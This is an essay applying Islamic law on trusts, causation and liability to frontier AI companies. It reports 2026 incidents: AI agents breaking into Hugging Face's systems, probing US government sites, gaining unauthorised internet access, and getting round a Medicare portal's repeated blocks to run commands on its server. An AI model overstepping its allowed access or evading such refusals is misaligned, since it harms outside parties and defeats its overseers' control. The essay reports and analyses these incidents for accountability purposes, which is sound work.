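After Egypt's army overthrew Mohamed Morsi in 2013, influential scholars relied on classical rulings that subjects must obey a usurper. Sayed (2018) objects that they ignored how the modern state differs from the setting in which those rulings developed. If jurists compared an AI company with a ruler, even to criticise it, the company might welcome the comparison because such rulings could be used to claim obedience.

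*Reconceptualizing Political Obedience in Islamic Thought* partly answers this question. It distinguishes obedience out of love and respect for just rulers from obedience out of necessity. Subjects obey in both cases, but the distinction allows a jurist to acknowledge that someone has power without approving of him.

A stronger reply is that a usurper of property has duties but no authority. Jurists upheld the acts of usurping rulers because the alternative was civil war or courts that nobody could rely on. A regulator can fine an AI company or stop a release without causing anything similar. The reason for granting authority therefore doesn't apply to the company, though the reason for imposing duties may. A careful version of the analogy would carry over only the duties. A jurist worried about how people would understand the word "trustee" could avoid it and say only that the company must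 answer for its power.

### From a bakery to a frontier AI company

The four candidate causes do not all apply to the same kinds of business. The water utility in the table is a private company that supplies a town of 40,000 people under a contract with the council.

| Candidate cause | Bakery | Water utility | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | No | Yes, by the council | Only where a government hires it for a task |
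| Holding what is not one's own | Only an umbrella that a customer left behind | Yes, if the water or pipes belong to the public | Users' files and conversations, but not the model |
| Effective control | No, customers can go elsewhere | Yes, over households with no other supply | Depends on whether people can avoid its decisions |
| Public benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes, for at least some of its products |

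Public benefit is present in every case, so it cannot explain why some carry a special duty. Every case also involves holding something that belongs to someone else, but that creates a trust only over the thing held. A baker holding a customer's umbrella, for example, is a trustee of the umbrella but not of the rest of the shop.

The utility satisfies every test, so it has the same drawback as the properly appointed caliph. Suppose instead that a farmer owns the only well for miles. Nobody appointed him, but Muhammad forbade people to withhold surplus water from others. Other people's dependence therefore limits what even an owner may do, which is good evidence that control can create duties. But the farmer's duty is narrow. He has to let thirsty travellers drink, though he doesn't have to show them his accounts or consult them about running the farm. A ruler's wider duties would need a further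 basis, such as lasting power to set the terms on which a whole community lives.

An AI company can be at several points on this scale at once. A woman who uses its model to correct her letters is like the bakery's customer, since she can switch to a rival in an afternoon. A firm that has built its main product on the model is more exposed, because a change in price or policy could ruin it, though it chose its supplier and may be able to rebuild. The hospital never chose anything, and its position is so far like that of a pedestrian, whom drivers can injure but do not govern. Its position would be closer to the town's if the company's decisions determined how safe the hospital was and neither the hospital nor its government could do much about them.

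## Whether frontier AI companies have power of that kind

If effective control over people is what makes a ruler a trustee, the argument about AI companies depends on whether they in fact have such control. A company would need to have a real choice about something important to people who could not easily refuse or go elsewhere. Events in late 2026 suggest that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do have this control, but more over some people than others.

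### Users, bystanders, the public and states

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Users had no say in the delay, but they could keep using the older models. An ordinary business, such as a bakery, can also decide not to sell a new product.

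A company has more power over its users when it changes a system they already rely on. AbuTaleb and colleagues, whose concern is religious questions, point out that an overnight update can introduce errors or biases without users' knowledge. They say the world's roughly 1.9 billion Muslims have too few qualified scholars, so in some places a Muslim who does not ask an AI system may have nobody to ask. Suppose a widow in such a place asks an AI system how to divide her husband's estate, and an update has made its answer worse. She could switch to a rival in minutes, but she would first have to notice the mistake.

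AI companies can also affect people who never chose to deal with them. During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The break-in shows only that OpenAI can do damage, as any driver can. But OpenAI also largely sets its own safety limits, whereas drivers must keep to a speed limit set by someone else. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and its own leaders decide what is sufficient. They therefore decide how much danger outsiders must live with, a decision people usually expect a government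 to make.

Power over what the public knows is harder to measure. AbuTaleb and colleagues worry that models trained mostly on English and Western material will gradually recast Islamic law in secular terms and will work poorly for speakers of Arabic, Urdu, Farsi and Malay. Their most striking figure comes from a 2021 Stanford study, in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produced violent associations in two-thirds of its responses to prompts about Muslims. AbuTaleb and colleagues accept that overt stereotypes are less of a problem in systems built for Islamic use, and they do not measure what today's users have come to believe. Unlike a censor, a company whose model picks up a bias from its data has not chosen that bias, though it can choose whether to correct it.

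There is better evidence that companies control what the public knows about AI itself. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, but the company disclosed this only on 25 September. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) mentions an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some internal models could ever be released safely. Outsiders learn about such models when the company or an insider chooses to disclose them.

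States can also depend on the companies, which lets a company set terms for a government. In early 2026, Anthropic had a public dispute with the Pentagon after saying that it would not let its technology be used to develop autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*. The United States can turn to another American supplier or pass a law, but most countries have fewer options. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that a handful of mainly American firms dominate the training of large models and the computing power it requires. They fear a new colonial dependence for Muslims, most of whom live in developing countries. But the US government holds some of this power, since it can restrict what American companies sell abroad.

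### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

OpenAI had done something similar a month earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that it moved resources towards safety.

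Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes OpenAI's condition for restarting in September: "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition leaves the judgment to OpenAI and does not mention a regulator. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI wrote these rules and, according to eWeek, was already rewriting them in August. The federal government was not eager to step in. President Trump said in the week of the pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

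A car maker that stops a production line because of faulty brakes also makes a decision that matters to strangers, and people don't call it a ruler. But a public authority can usually order a car maker to recall its cars, so OpenAI's restart is more revealing than its pause. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, and by then the models were barred from the internet in training, Reuters reported. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors those that its own staff use. Under OpenAI's condition for restarting, the people whose websites the agents had probed had no chance to ask whether the new safeguards were good enough.

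The episode also shows that the company's power was limited, since OpenAI could stop only itself, whereas a ruler's order binds everyone in his territory. OpenAI has since proposed "pacing the frontier", with leading companies acting together and governments changing their incentives. In its plans for AI policy, OpenAI says it will work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support". If the few leading companies agreed among themselves when to slow down, without government involvement, they would be much closer to governing than OpenAI was in September.

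OpenAI deserves some credit for the pause. It gave up training time to deal with a danger that fell partly on outsiders, as one would hope a person with the virtue of amanah would do. But even an honest guardian of a child's money has to account for it, and the child may still not know whom to ask.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Two months later, AI executives argued publicly about how much authority people should eventually give to the systems they build. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

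Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei argued that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

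Executives at other AI companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, he said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

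The evidence about opinion inside Anthropic comes from people Mills does not name, but Amodei's remarks are on record. Most of them fit his distinction, since one can want AI to drive cars without wanting it to run a country. The passage about distributing resources fits less well because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Some tasks also fall on both sides of the distinction. An AI system that assigns hospital beds, for example, decides which patients wait.

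None of this shows that AI companies govern anybody now, and a prediction about superintelligence does not create a duty today. The companies have delegated the most to AI in their own work. Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei thinks that limits may be necessary when AI helps to build its successors. If a government let a company's model make decisions, the company would find it harder to claim that it only sells software, because it would control the training and updates that shape those decisions.

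### How a company differs from a ruler

An AI company's users can leave, rivals compete with it, states can regulate it, and it has no police or courts. These limits on its power do not protect everyone equally.

| Difference | People who rely on a system | People who never agreed to it | What the public knows | States that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can leave | Yes, though a business built on one model may find it costly | No help, since they have nothing to leave | Helps one reader, but not the public around her | Possible, but slow for ministries that have built services on a model |
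| Rivals compete | Helps with price and quality | May make things worse by rewarding haste | Helps only if rivals do not share the same gaps | Helps most if a rival is based in another country |
| States can regulate | Yes | Yes, if a state with authority over the company acts | Partly, through rules on disclosure | Much easier for the United States than for a small importer |
| Companies have no police or courts | True | True | True | True |

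AI companies' lack of police and courts matters most. A caliph could imprison people and fight those who refused to obey him. If OpenAI dislikes what a user does, it can close her account, but it cannot arrest her or stop her from using a rival. This is a good reason not to give companies any of a ruler's claim to obedience. It is a weaker reason to excuse them from a trustee's duties, because an orphan's guardian has no police either. But the guardian has legal authority over the child's affairs, and no law gives an AI company comparable authority over a hospital.

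Ordinary users can leave, which protects them well. Competition protects them further, and if it failed, jurists' old rulings against hoarding and monopoly would be a more natural response than a public trust. But competition does little for bystanders. If a company delays a release to protect hospitals, it may lose customers to its rivals, so competition can leave the hospitals worse off.

AI companies are not sovereign, because states can regulate them and some already do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI also asks governments for more regulation, including stronger public bodies to test models before release.

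A company that answers to a government could still be a trustee. A provincial governor answered to the caliph, and a guardian answers to a judge, but both positions are trusts. Regulation affects who can hold the company to account. The state has a duty too, because article 58 of the Majalla requires rulers to act for their subjects' benefit. A government that could limit dangerous models but leaves the matter to OpenAI may be neglecting its own trust, whether or not OpenAI is also a trustee.

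The case for a public trust is therefore strongest for people who never agreed to deal with an AI company. A frontier developer decides how much risk they face, they cannot opt out, and the market gives them little protection because they are not customers. The case is next strongest for a small state whose public services depend on one foreign supplier, if that supplier could cut it off. It is weak for most individual users, who need honest dealing and good consumer law more than a trustee. As for public knowledge, companies clearly control information about their own models, but evidence that they control what people believe is still limited.

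This would change if a regulator set the acceptable level of risk and could check whether companies kept to it. The companies would then be closer to drivers, who follow rules that others set, than to rulers. In late 2026, OpenAI still set most of the rules it applied to its own pause.

### Developers that belong to a state

The comparison with a ruler is much easier to make when the ruler owns the company. In May 2025, Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched and became chairman of Humain, an AI company under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, has built the Falcon family of models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser, has chaired the AI company G42. Gulf funds also invest in American developers, but in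 these cases the state helps run the developer.

These developers are not frontier AI companies in the sense used here, because their models are less capable than the best from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They are still a useful test because the argument applies to them without an analogy. The officials who control them hold public office and spend public money, and Islamic writers have long described both as trusts.

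When a state owns an AI developer, the usual differences between a company and a ruler also shrink or disappear. The owner has police and courts, and it would be regulating itself. Citizens may still prefer a foreign model, but the state can block it or require public offices to use the state's own. Such a company therefore has the clearest case for holding its power as a trust, but an independent check on it may also be the hardest to find. Al-Sarakhsi's classical rule would let any member of the public challenge a harmful transfer of public property to the company, though a modern court might not hear the case.

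Hamdy, in *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, is much more optimistic. She praises the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Islamic World, in which the Saudi government's data and AI authority sets standards for fairness, human dignity and oversight. She regards the charter as a foundation that other countries could adopt, with Humain as its engine, and wants the region to produce enforceable standards. Her article is an opinion piece and gives no example of the charter stopping Humain or any ministry from doing something. Such an example would be more persuasive than the list of values, because the same government wrote the charter and owns Humain.

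State ownership also complicates the remedy that AbuTaleb and colleagues propose for dependence on American firms. They want Muslim-majority societies to build their own regional cloud networks, computing clusters, and models trained on data that respects orthodox Islamic commitments. They compare this to how early scholars protected religious knowledge by checking who had transmitted each hadith. But those scholars were checking other people's reports, whereas a government that builds a model and also chooses its religious data would be checking its own work. Citizens might become more dependent on their rulers even as the country became less dependent on American firms.

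### What Muslims have said to the companies

Muslim writers have mostly addressed the companies indirectly. *Humility or Hubris* (Canadian Muslim Journal, November 2026) responded to a Toronto lecture by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He had warned of a high risk that AI would take over within three years. The editorial cites Qur'an 96:6–7, which says that people overstep every limit when they think themselves self-sufficient. It calls for global limits on superintelligence, independent safety audits, and a say for people outside Silicon Valley, including faith communities.

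The editorial also objects that supporters of superintelligence describe it as though it were God. It does not mention Anthropic on this point, but Mills had reported four days earlier that an old Anthropic slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". For a Muslim, that language offends against the unity of God, apart from any question about trusts. Of the editorial's proposals, the audit comes closest to an enforceable trust because it would let an outsider examine what a company is doing. The editorial does not say who would conduct the audit or what would happen to a company that failed it.

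Some American Muslims are preparing to take part in these discussions. AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* offers a free five-unit course on AI and public policy, and its creators tested the materials with partners including a mosque in Oakland and Zaytuna College, a Muslim college in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for it. The course may make citizens better informed, but it does not involve questioning any company.

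Two meetings in 2026 brought religious leaders and the technology industry together. At the first, the "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York in the spring, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists participants from Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organisations, and quotes a rabbi who took part. It names no Muslim organisation, though its list may be incomplete. The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

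The article mentions no promise by either company. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helped lead the initiative, hopes it will eventually produce norms or principles that companies will follow. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, thinks such efforts are at best a distraction. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, sees some public relations in them but also some sincere questioning.

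The second meeting was a session at the AI for Good summit, which a United Nations agency organises, in Geneva in July. The Muslim Council of Elders, an Abu Dhabi-based body of scholars under the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, held it with Globethics, an ethics foundation. Al Bayan's *مجلس حكماء المسلمين يجمع قادة الأديان ورواد التكنولوجيا في جنيف* (2026) describes the session as the first event in the summit's history to bring religious leaders and the technology industry together. None of the speakers it names represented a frontier AI company. They included a Vatican delegate who directs technology ethics at an American university centre, a Hindu academic and an executive of Tunisia's national telecoms company.

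The participants agreed that AI should be a global public good and that governments, companies and religious leaders should work together to turn ethical principles into policy. Their statement doesn't require anyone to change what they do. It also leaves open whether a public good may stay in private hands, a question that anyone making a claim about trusteeship would have to answer.

A signed version of the "Faith-AI Covenant" could do more than either meeting has done. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders inspect a model before release, a Muslim could hold them to verse 5:1, on keeping agreements, without first proving that they resemble rulers. The agreement would help a hospital only if it also let the hospital, or someone acting for it, complain when a company broke the agreement.

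## Who answers when an AI system does harm

Under Islamic law, anyone who damages another person's property may owe compensation, whether or not they are a trustee. A hospital could therefore have a claim against an AI company without proving that the company holds its power as a trust. The claim would depend on how the company caused the loss. Being a trustee could make the company's liability heavier or lighter.

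### Direct and indirect causes

Jurists distinguish a direct causer of harm (*mubashir*), whose own act does the damage, from an indirect one (*mutasabbib*), whose act leads to damage through something else. In the Majalla's example, a man cuts the cord of a hanging lamp, and the lamp falls and breaks. He has destroyed the cord directly and the lamp indirectly.

Someone who directly causes a loss pays for it even if he did nothing forbidden and meant no harm. If he slips in a neighbour's house and breaks a jar, he owes its price. Someone who causes a loss indirectly pays only if his act was wrongful and clearly led to the loss, as when a man digs a well in a public road without permission and an animal falls in. If both kinds of causer contribute, the direct one normally pays alone. So if a second man throws the animal into the well, he alone owes its price.

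Hanafi jurists say that a person who tells a thief where to find someone's valuables is not liable for the theft, because the thief chose to steal. But they make an exception for a depositary who tells a thief where he keeps a deposit. He must pay, because he had undertaken to guard it.

Liability (daman) does not depend on sin. A starving man may eat a stranger's bread without sinning, but under the Majalla he must pay for it later. A small child who breaks a window cannot sin, but the cost still comes out of the child's own property. A man who throws a stone at the window out of spite and misses has sinned but owes nothing. An executive who truthfully says she meant no harm may have answered the moral accusation, but her company may still have to pay.

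### An AI system as a tool

AbuTaleb and colleagues apply these categories to AI. In their view, an AI system has no will or moral agency, so it is a tool and cannot be a causer of either kind. Liability falls on the programmer, the deployer (whoever puts the system into use) or the user, depending on whose conduct led to the harm.

AbuTaleb and colleagues think harm generally comes from a decision to put an immature or opaque system into a risky setting, often for speed or profit. They reject comparing the AI system to a child who accidentally breaks something in a shop or to a trained dog that does damage. Developers can constrain an AI system by adding guardrails, making it check its output, or requiring a person to approve what it does.

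Their conclusion is sensible, but one of their reasons is not quite right. They say that only morally accountable human beings can be direct or indirect causers, yet a small child who breaks a window is not morally accountable and still owes for it. A better reason is that an AI system owns nothing and has no dhimma, the capacity to owe and be owed.

Comparing an AI system to a child or an animal could also help a company avoid liability under the old rules. Under the Majalla, a guardian does not pay for what a child breaks. The child's own property pays for it, and if he has none, the victim waits until he does. An AI system would never have property, so its victim would never be paid. The owner of an animal does not pay for harm that it does of its own accord, unless he saw the damage happening and did not stop it, or ignored a neighbour's warning to tie up a dog that bites. A company that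 compared its model to an animal might therefore avoid paying for the first harm the model did, before anyone had warned the company.

Owners can constrain their dogs too, so the possibility of constraint separates AI systems from animals less clearly than AbuTaleb and colleagues suggest. A stronger difference is that the company made the model, and chose both the training that shaped its behaviour and the tools it can use.

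Other writers describe AI systems in more human terms. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, on the Australian case discussed below, describes a model as hacking a government system "of its own volition". A court that took this literally could treat the model as the direct causer and the company as an indirect one. The company might then owe nothing, leaving the victim with a claim only against the software.

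An archer is the direct causer of whatever his arrow hits, so he pays for the damage even if he was careful. If an AI system is a tool in the same sense as the arrow, whoever sets it running pays for any damage it causes. AbuTaleb and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They mostly write about negligence and foreseeable harm, which suits an indirect causer better. The two approaches lead to different results when nobody foresaw the harm.

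### Harm that nobody foresaw

The Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani discusses a tenant who burns the stubble on his land and whose fire spreads and burns something next door. The tenant does not have to pay for the damage, because he caused it indirectly and had a right to burn his stubble. Some jurists limited this ruling to fires lit in calm air. If the wind was already unsettled, the tenant has to pay, because he knew the fire would not stay on his land.

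An AI agent that works for hours on a broad instruction is more like the fire than the arrow, because the user chooses the goal but not the steps the agent takes to reach it. On this comparison, the company's liability depends on what it knew about the conditions that could lead the agent to cause harm, just as liability for the fire depends on what the person who lit it knew about the wind.

A company that cannot predict what its agent will do has a good reason to limit where the agent can go, even though it might argue in its defence that it could not have known. AbuTaleb and colleagues write that even a model's creators cannot fully explain its responses, and they tell jurists to consider whether a system can produce results that its programmer neither intended nor could foresee. But a developer can know that an agent might do harm without knowing which harm, just as a farmer can know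 that fire spreads without knowing which field will burn.

Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, argue that AI systems whose own developers poorly understand them conflict with justice (*'adl*), which requires transparency and fair treatment. If so, using such a system may be wrongful even before it harms anyone, which would satisfy the main condition for indirect liability. Their examples concern decisions about people, such as lending and criminal justice, so a jurist would need a further argument to extend this to an agent that does research.

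The medical precedent that AbuTaleb and colleagues favour applies only in some cases. The hadith they cite holds a person liable if he practises medicine without being known as a practitioner and harms a patient. Some scholars find a gap in its chain of transmission, though many accept it as a basis for rulings. Classical jurists generally excused a competent physician who treated a patient with permission and proper care. A company that sold an AI system as a medical adviser without testing it for that use would be close to the position of the person in the hadith, while one that had tested its system thoroughly could claim the same excuse as a competent physician.

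Under the stubble rule, the victim would bear some losses because the company was careful and conditions seemed safe. The archer's rule would make the company pay for those losses. The principle behind mudaraba, that gain goes with the risk of loss, supports the archer's rule, since the company profits from the agent and the victim does not.

### Harm with several causes

In the imaginary case, the AI company's board overrode its safety team, and criminals used the new model to shut down a hospital. Under the ordinary rule, the criminals alone must pay because they directly caused the harm, and the company owes nothing even though its directors had received a warning. The hospital will probably never find the criminals. AbuTaleb and colleagues would make an exception if the harm could not reasonably be traced to the direct actor, but this harm can be. Their list of programmer, deployer and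 user does not settle how to divide a loss when all three contributed.

The case of the depositary who helped the thief suggests a way to hold the company liable. He must pay because he had a duty to guard the goods, while a passer-by who gave the same help does not. By analogy, the company would be liable for misuse of its model against hospitals only if it had a duty to protect them from it. A public trust would create that duty, so trusteeship could determine whether the company owes full compensation or none.

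A court might also divide the loss. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama relates a case that Ali reportedly decided about three girls at play. One was riding on another's shoulders when the third pinched the carrier. The carrier jumped, and the rider fell and died. Ali had the families of the pincher and the carrier each pay a third of the compensation, and nobody paid the last third because the rider had joined in the game.

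The carrier's jump directly caused the harm, but she jumped because she was pinched, so the pincher's family also had to pay. By analogy, a developer and a hospital software firm could share the cost if the firm connected an unreliable model to patients' records without checking it. The precedent is less useful for criminals, who are not reacting to what someone else did to them. Equal shares would also be crude if one company had ignored repeated warnings and the other had made a small mistake.

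### How trusteeship can lower liability

A trustee must pay for a loss only if they were at fault, while a person with a hand of liability must pay for any loss. Suppose an AI company stores a customer's designs, and a failure in its data centre destroys them. Recreating the designs would cost $50,000. If the company is a trustee, the customer must prove fault to recover that money. If it has a hand of liability, it owes the $50,000 whatever caused the failure.

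This protection covers only what the trustee lawfully holds, so the customer in the Majalla's china shop still pays for the other cups. An AI company that keeps users' files could claim similar protection for them, but not for a stranger's server, which nobody gave it permission to hold. Jurists who extended the ruler's trust to companies would have to apply the same limit.

Trusteeship can also raise liability. Under the usual Hanafi rule, a stranger who walks past a burning warehouse is not liable for the goods inside, but a depositary who could have carried them out is. Treating an AI company as a trustee therefore helps victims if the company would otherwise count as a stranger, but hurts them if it would otherwise have to pay for any loss.

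### Whether the craftsmen's rule should apply

Early authorities made launderers and dyers prove that a loss was not their fault, because customers could not see into the workshop. A trustee normally does not have to prove this, but the same reasoning could shift the burden of proof to an AI company even if it is a trustee.

In one respect the case for reversing it is stronger than it was for launderers, because the victim of an AI agent may not know that anything happened, whereas a customer whose cloth disappears at least knows that it is gone. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI classed two new incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Even a victim who knows of an incident usually depends on the company's records to show what its agent did and what precautions its staff took.

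Trustees are treated leniently because they are doing the owner a favour, as a neighbour does by looking after someone's jewellery. That reason is also weaker here, because a company that runs an agent for its own research is not doing the owner of a distant website a favour.

The rule for craftsmen protected people who had handed over their goods, but the website's owner handed over nothing. That probably makes his case stronger, because a customer could take his cloth to another launderer, while the owner did not choose the company and could not have avoided it. Even so, critics reject the rule as a basis for analogy, so a jurist would do better to argue from public interest (maslaha).

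A more serious difficulty is that a company may stop looking for incidents if it has to pay for each one it finds. A launderer cannot keep a customer from noticing a missing coat, but an AI company can choose not to search its old records. Changing the burden of proof would therefore also require a duty to report incidents (see "What giving account would require of an AI company").

The reasoning supports making AI companies prove that they were careful, but not making them pay for every harm. Even the craftsmen's rule had an exception for overwhelming events, such as a fire that sweeps a whole street. An AI company could clear itself by showing that it had tested its agent, restricted its access and monitored what it did. It should not be able to treat the agent's surprising behaviour as an overwhelming event, because such a fire starts outside the workshop, while the agent is part of the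 company's own operation.

### The Medicare portal breach

An Australian case from June 2026 shows how much the choice of rule matters. OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The model lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time.

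The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks. In a later email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The agency's staff confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

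Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that there was no evidence of harm to any individual. In November he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

Suppose investigating the breach cost Services Australia 1 million Australian dollars. Classical compensation mainly replaces property that someone has destroyed or made less valuable, so a strict jurist might not count this cost. If a court did count it, the rules would work as follows.

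| Rule | What Services Australia must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee liability | That OpenAI overstepped its authority or neglected a precaution | It probably recovers the money, if it can get the evidence |
| Trustee liability with the craftsmen's burden of proof | That the agent caused the loss | It recovers the money unless OpenAI proves that it was careful |
| Strict liability, which does not depend on fault | That the agent caused the loss | It recovers the money |
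| Indirect causation | That running the agent in this way was wrongful and led to the loss | It recovers the money if OpenAI should have known the risk |

Strict liability fits the facts best, because the portal's blocks were a refusal, much like that of the host who tells a guest not to touch a glass. OpenAI did not hold the portal with anyone's permission, so it was not a trustee. If a court treated it as one, Services Australia would have to prove fault, which it would not otherwise have to do.

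OpenAI responded to the accusation of wrongdoing by saying that its models had taken "actions we did not intend" (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). The lack of intent matters to whether anybody sinned, but someone who directly causes harm is liable even if the harm was unintended. This defence would help OpenAI more if it had caused the harm only indirectly, because it could then compare itself to someone who lit a fire on a calm day and had no reason to expect it to spread.

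The evidence on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach is mixed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could easily have prevented it, for example by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnecting it would also have ended the research, which depended on the internet, but OpenAI could instead have made the agent stop after repeated refusals. Dana McKay of RMIT University said that developers program such models to overcome obstacles. If so, OpenAI had reason to expect trouble when a website refused its agent. However, the attacks on other platforms that led OpenAI to review its agents' behaviour happened in July, so they are not evidence of what it knew in June.

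The portal's vulnerability does not change the result much, because a weakness in a system does not excuse whoever exploits it. Unlike the girl on her friend's shoulders, Services Australia had not joined in the activity. But it should pay to fix the vulnerability, which existed before the AI agent arrived.

The OpenAI researcher who asked about medicine spending is hard to blame, because the question was innocent. The people there who let an agent without the usual safeguards work on the open internet were more at fault. Walsh wanted the company's officers to answer for the breach, and under the ordinary rules on fault, their responsibility would depend on what each of them knew and could have stopped.

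A similar problem of proof arises in Australian criminal law. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that to prove the offence of unauthorised access, a prosecutor must show fault in a person or company, because an AI agent cannot have intent or knowledge. He expected this to be very difficult when an agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

A government review has since suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model and do not take reasonable steps to stop it from behaving harmfully. This closely resembles a trustee's liability for neglect, except that it punishes the company instead of compensating the victim. Classical law also let the authorities punish wrongdoing at their discretion (*ta'zir*) when there was little or no loss to repay. Such a punishment would suit the Medicare breach better than a claim for damages, since even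 1 million dollars would mean little to OpenAI.

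## What giving account would require of an AI company

A trustee has duties even when nothing has gone wrong and no compensation or punishment is due. He may not make private profit from his position, and he must explain how he has used what he holds. Someone must be able to check his explanation and dismiss him if he betrays the trust. Writers on Islam and AI often mention accountability but rarely derive these duties separately, so applying them to an AI company requires some inference at each step.

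### The tax collector's gifts

*Sahih al-Bukhari 6979* relates that Muhammad sent Ibn al-Lutbiyya to collect the alms tax from a tribe, the Banu Sulaym, and called him to account on his return. The collector handed over the tax but kept some things he said were gifts. Muhammad asked why he had not stayed in his parents' house to see whether gifts would come to him there. He then repeated the complaint in a public address and warned that anyone who took something unlawfully would meet God carrying it, whether a grunting camel, a mooing cow or a bleating sheep.

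The presents were a problem because people had given them to Ibn al-Lutbiyya as a tax collector, perhaps hoping that he would count their herds in their favor. Nobody accused him of keeping any of the tax, and the treasury may have received every animal it was owed. Muhammad's question tests whether the man would have received the gain without his post.

The collector was still entitled to be paid, since verse 9:60 of the Qur'an includes alms administrators among those who may receive a share of the alms. The managing partner in a mudaraba likewise takes the share of profit that he and the investor agreed on. A trustee can therefore earn money from his position without being disloyal if the people entitled to set his pay have agreed to it.

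A company with investors exists to make money, and nearly all its income depends on its position. Muhammad's test of whether a gain would have come without the position would therefore, if applied literally, condemn all of OpenAI's revenue, including subscription fees. It makes more sense to treat the price that customers knowingly pay as the company's wage and apply the test to any gains beyond that. A director who arranged early access to a powerful model for another firm in which she owned shares would fail the test. So would an employee who learned that an unreleased model could break into a bank's software and bet against the bank's shares.

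The imaginary release that shut down a hospital is harder to judge. Suppose the five directors who overrode the safety team owned shares, and the early release raised their value. The shareholders had agreed to let directors own shares, but the hospital had agreed to nothing. On the weak claim, each director will answer to God if the prospect of gain swayed the vote. On the strong claim, directors with large holdings should probably not decide how much danger outsiders must bear.

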